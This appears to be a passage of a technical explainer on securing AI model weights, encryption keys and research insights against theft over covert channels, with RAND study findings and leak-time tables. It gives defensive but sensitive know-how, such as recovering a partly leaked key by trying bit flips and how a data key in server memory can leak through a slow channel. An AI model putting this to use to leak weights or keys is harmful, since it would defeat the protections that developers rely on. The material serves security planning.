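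Having the encrypted copy also helps the attacker correct errors in the key. A key with one wrong bit does not work, but the attacker can test corrected versions on the stolen file. If each bit has a 1% chance of arriving wrong, a 256-bit key will typically contain two or three errors. A modern computer can try all of the roughly 9 billion ways to change up to five bits, which would recover the key about 95% of the time.

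Guessing missing bits helps less. Even an attacker who could try 2^64 keys would still need the channel to deliver the other 192 bits.

Replacing an encryption key does not protect a copy that a thief already has, because the old key still opens it. Many systems encrypt each file with its own data key and encrypt the data keys with a master key, so replacing only the master key leaves the data keys unchanged. To make a stolen backup permanently unreadable, the developer has to re-encrypt its own copy with a new data key and destroy every copy of the old data key before that key leaks.

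A developer could also make the secret larger by encrypting each megabyte of the checkpoint with a separate random key. The million keys would take up 32 megabytes, and leaking them all at 1 bit per second would take about eight years. This defense fails if a single master key protects the list of keys and the attacker has also stolen the encrypted list.

### Keeping keys in hardware

A hardware security module stores keys and uses them on behalf of other computers without releasing them. If the master key never leaves the module, a Trojan horse on a server cannot read it, so it cannot leak the key through a covert channel.

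The data key may still be exposed. Security modules are usually too slow to decrypt a terabyte, so a server often has the module decrypt only the data key and then uses that key in its own memory. A Trojan horse on the server can leak the data key in about four minutes at 1 bit per second. A thief who has the one backup encrypted with that key can then decrypt it without the master key.

The protection is much stronger if dedicated hardware also does the bulk decryption and never exposes the data key to software. A malicious program can then read only the decrypted weights, so it has to leak the weights themselves, which are again too large to send quickly through a slow channel.

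A hardware security module does not stop an authorised program or administrator from misusing a key. Someone who can log in to the module might ask it to decrypt a data key from a stolen backup. The module should refuse to release data keys, or at least limit and record requests for them. The passwords and access tokens that authorise these requests are small secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider side-channel attacks impractical for full model weights but more feasible for keys and credentials.

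They also list physical attacks on the module, such as drilling into it, freezing it, or measuring its timing and power use. The module therefore needs a secure room as well as secure software.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

The RAND study is mainly about "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These include ways to design and train a model, improve it after training and run it more cheaply. The study excludes weights, raw training data and knowledge that is already public.

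RAND consulted 20 specialists through a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten separately. On worksheets, the specialists marked which attacks were feasible for attackers of five levels of ability, and which defences would work. The researchers converted the yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and calculated "gap scores", which compared the attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defences. They used these scores to adjust their proposed security levels, and interviewed eight experts about the reasoning behind the ratings.

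The study lists 44 ways to steal insights. Most come from RAND's 2024 report on model weights, but six are new, mainly because people can tell each other insights. The new ones include getting an employee to reveal information in conversation, learning it from a former employee, and looking over a researcher's shoulder.

Workshop participants said that even some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their example was the transformer's attention mechanism, the design behind today's language models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, and concluded that insights lack a natural "size defense".

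A visible screen can be enough to leak a secret. The study cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered ordinary offices rather than AI laboratories, but researchers who work on trains and at conferences are probably at least as exposed.

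The specialists considered leaks through people the most serious threat. This is credible, since a researcher who knows a secret can describe it in half a minute without a covert channel. But the specialists were judging what could happen, and the study does not measure how often insights leak by each route. RAND's table of expertise lists one specialist in AI research and three in human intelligence, so the group was better qualified to judge how secrets leak than which technical ideas are worth stealing.

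### Protecting insights compared with protecting weights

At the second of RAND's five security levels and above, a developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. This rule would be very hard to apply to insights, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND's 2024 report had already made this point about a model's architecture, or basic design. It noted that the architecture is much smaller than the weights, that more people need to know it, and that it can leave over a network or in an engineer's mind.

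Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, which limit what each person and computer can reveal. In their example, a researcher who prepares training data needs to know how another team's secret recipe responds to different data. At level 3, a member of that team writes a summary that leaves out the technique itself, and the system records the transfer. An attacker who takes over the researcher's computers gets only the summary. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so those keys need as much protection as the recipe. At level 5, the teams work in separate buildings and no one may belong to both.

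These measures make research harder, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The specialists disagreed about whether the benefits justified the loss of productivity. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing. Most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential against nation states, while some from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether they were necessary or worth the cost.

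The two kinds of secret also differ in what a thief gains. Someone who steals model weights can run the model immediately, without doing any research. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough computers, data and engineers, but that person can apply it to several generations of models. A developer therefore cannot assume that small secrets are worth less than large ones.

### How large other secrets are

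Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights fit into a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline can require tens of thousands of lines of code. Fine-tuning adapters, the small add-ons described earlier, are 10 to 200 megabytes. The table is based on these published sizes, with the sentences counted as 500 characters and the code as 30,000 lines of 40 characters each.

The other two text sizes are assumptions: 2,000 words for the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and 50 pages of 3,000 characters each for the written training recipe.

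| Secret | Size | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second | At 5 kb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea in a few sentences | 500 bytes | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 40 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| System prompt | 12 kilobytes | 11 days | 27 hours | 16 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Training recipe | 150 kilobytes | 139 days | 14 days | 3.3 hours | 4 minutes |
| Source code | 1.2 megabytes | 3 years | 111 days | 27 hours | 32 minutes |
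| Small adapter | 10 megabytes | 25 years | 2.5 years | 9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Large adapter | 200 megabytes | 507 years | 51 years | 6 months | 3.7 days |

Limiting a covert channel to 1 bit per second protects an adapter fairly well but does little to protect a written recipe. At 5 kb/s, any of these secrets could leak within a week.

The times for text are probably too long, because an attacker can compress the text to about a fifth of its size. The attacker can also send only part of it. If 50 lines of the pipeline contain the new technique, those lines take up about 2 kilobytes and leak in less than five hours at 1 bit per second. Sending only part of a checkpoint doesn't help in the same way, because a small part of the weights is of little use.

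Training data is far larger than any of these secrets. RAND's 2024 report repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, which would make it even harder to leak through a slow channel than the weights. But developers collect much of their training data from public sources, and a thief could often do the same.

### Setting a limit for each secret

The small message criterion gives a way to set these limits, since it specifies how many bits may leak, in what time and how accurately. If a secret needs n bits and must stay secret for a time τ, the total rate of all channels must stay below n/τ. The table assumes that a thief compresses a one-terabyte checkpoint to a sixteenth of its size and text to a fifth, and guesses 64 bits of the key. The periods of secrecy are rough guesses too, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an insight may keep its value for weeks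 to years.

| Secret | Bits needed (n) | Time to protect (τ) | Total rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 500 billion | 2 years | 7.9 kb/s |
| Small adapter | 80 million | 1 year | 2.5 bits per second |
| Source code | 1.9 million | 1 year | One bit every 16 seconds |
| Training recipe | 240,000 | 1 year | One bit every 2 minutes |
| Key to a stolen backup | 192 | 2 years | One bit every 3.8 days |

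A developer should also count inaccurate copies as leaks, including a recipe with many wrong letters and even the key to a stolen backup if 98% of the key's bits are correct.

An advertising system shows what it might take to enforce a limit as low as the key's. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) describes an untrusted model that runs in a web browser and guesses the user's profession. Its only output is a four-part label, which a small trusted program releases to each site at most once per week. The program sometimes replaces part of the label with a random alternative. If a part has four possible values and the program keeps the true one 87% of the time, that part can carry at most 1.24 bits.

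Together, the four parts can carry at most 5.3 bits per site per week. The designers compare this with an 18-bit "fingerprint" that would identify the user's browser. The fingerprint would take more than three weeks to leak to one site, but a secret of one or two bits could leak in the first week. Even at this rate, a 256-bit key could leak in about 48 weeks, yet few programs on an AI cluster could do useful work if limited to one short label per week.

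A bandwidth limit applies to everything behind the same boundary, so a cluster that holds both a checkpoint and its decryption key needs the stricter limit that the key requires. If the developer moves the key to a separate system, the cluster can keep a limit of several kilobits per second for the checkpoint. The hardware that decrypts the checkpoint must then never give the key to the cluster's software. Otherwise, only the looser limit will protect the key whenever a server loads the model.
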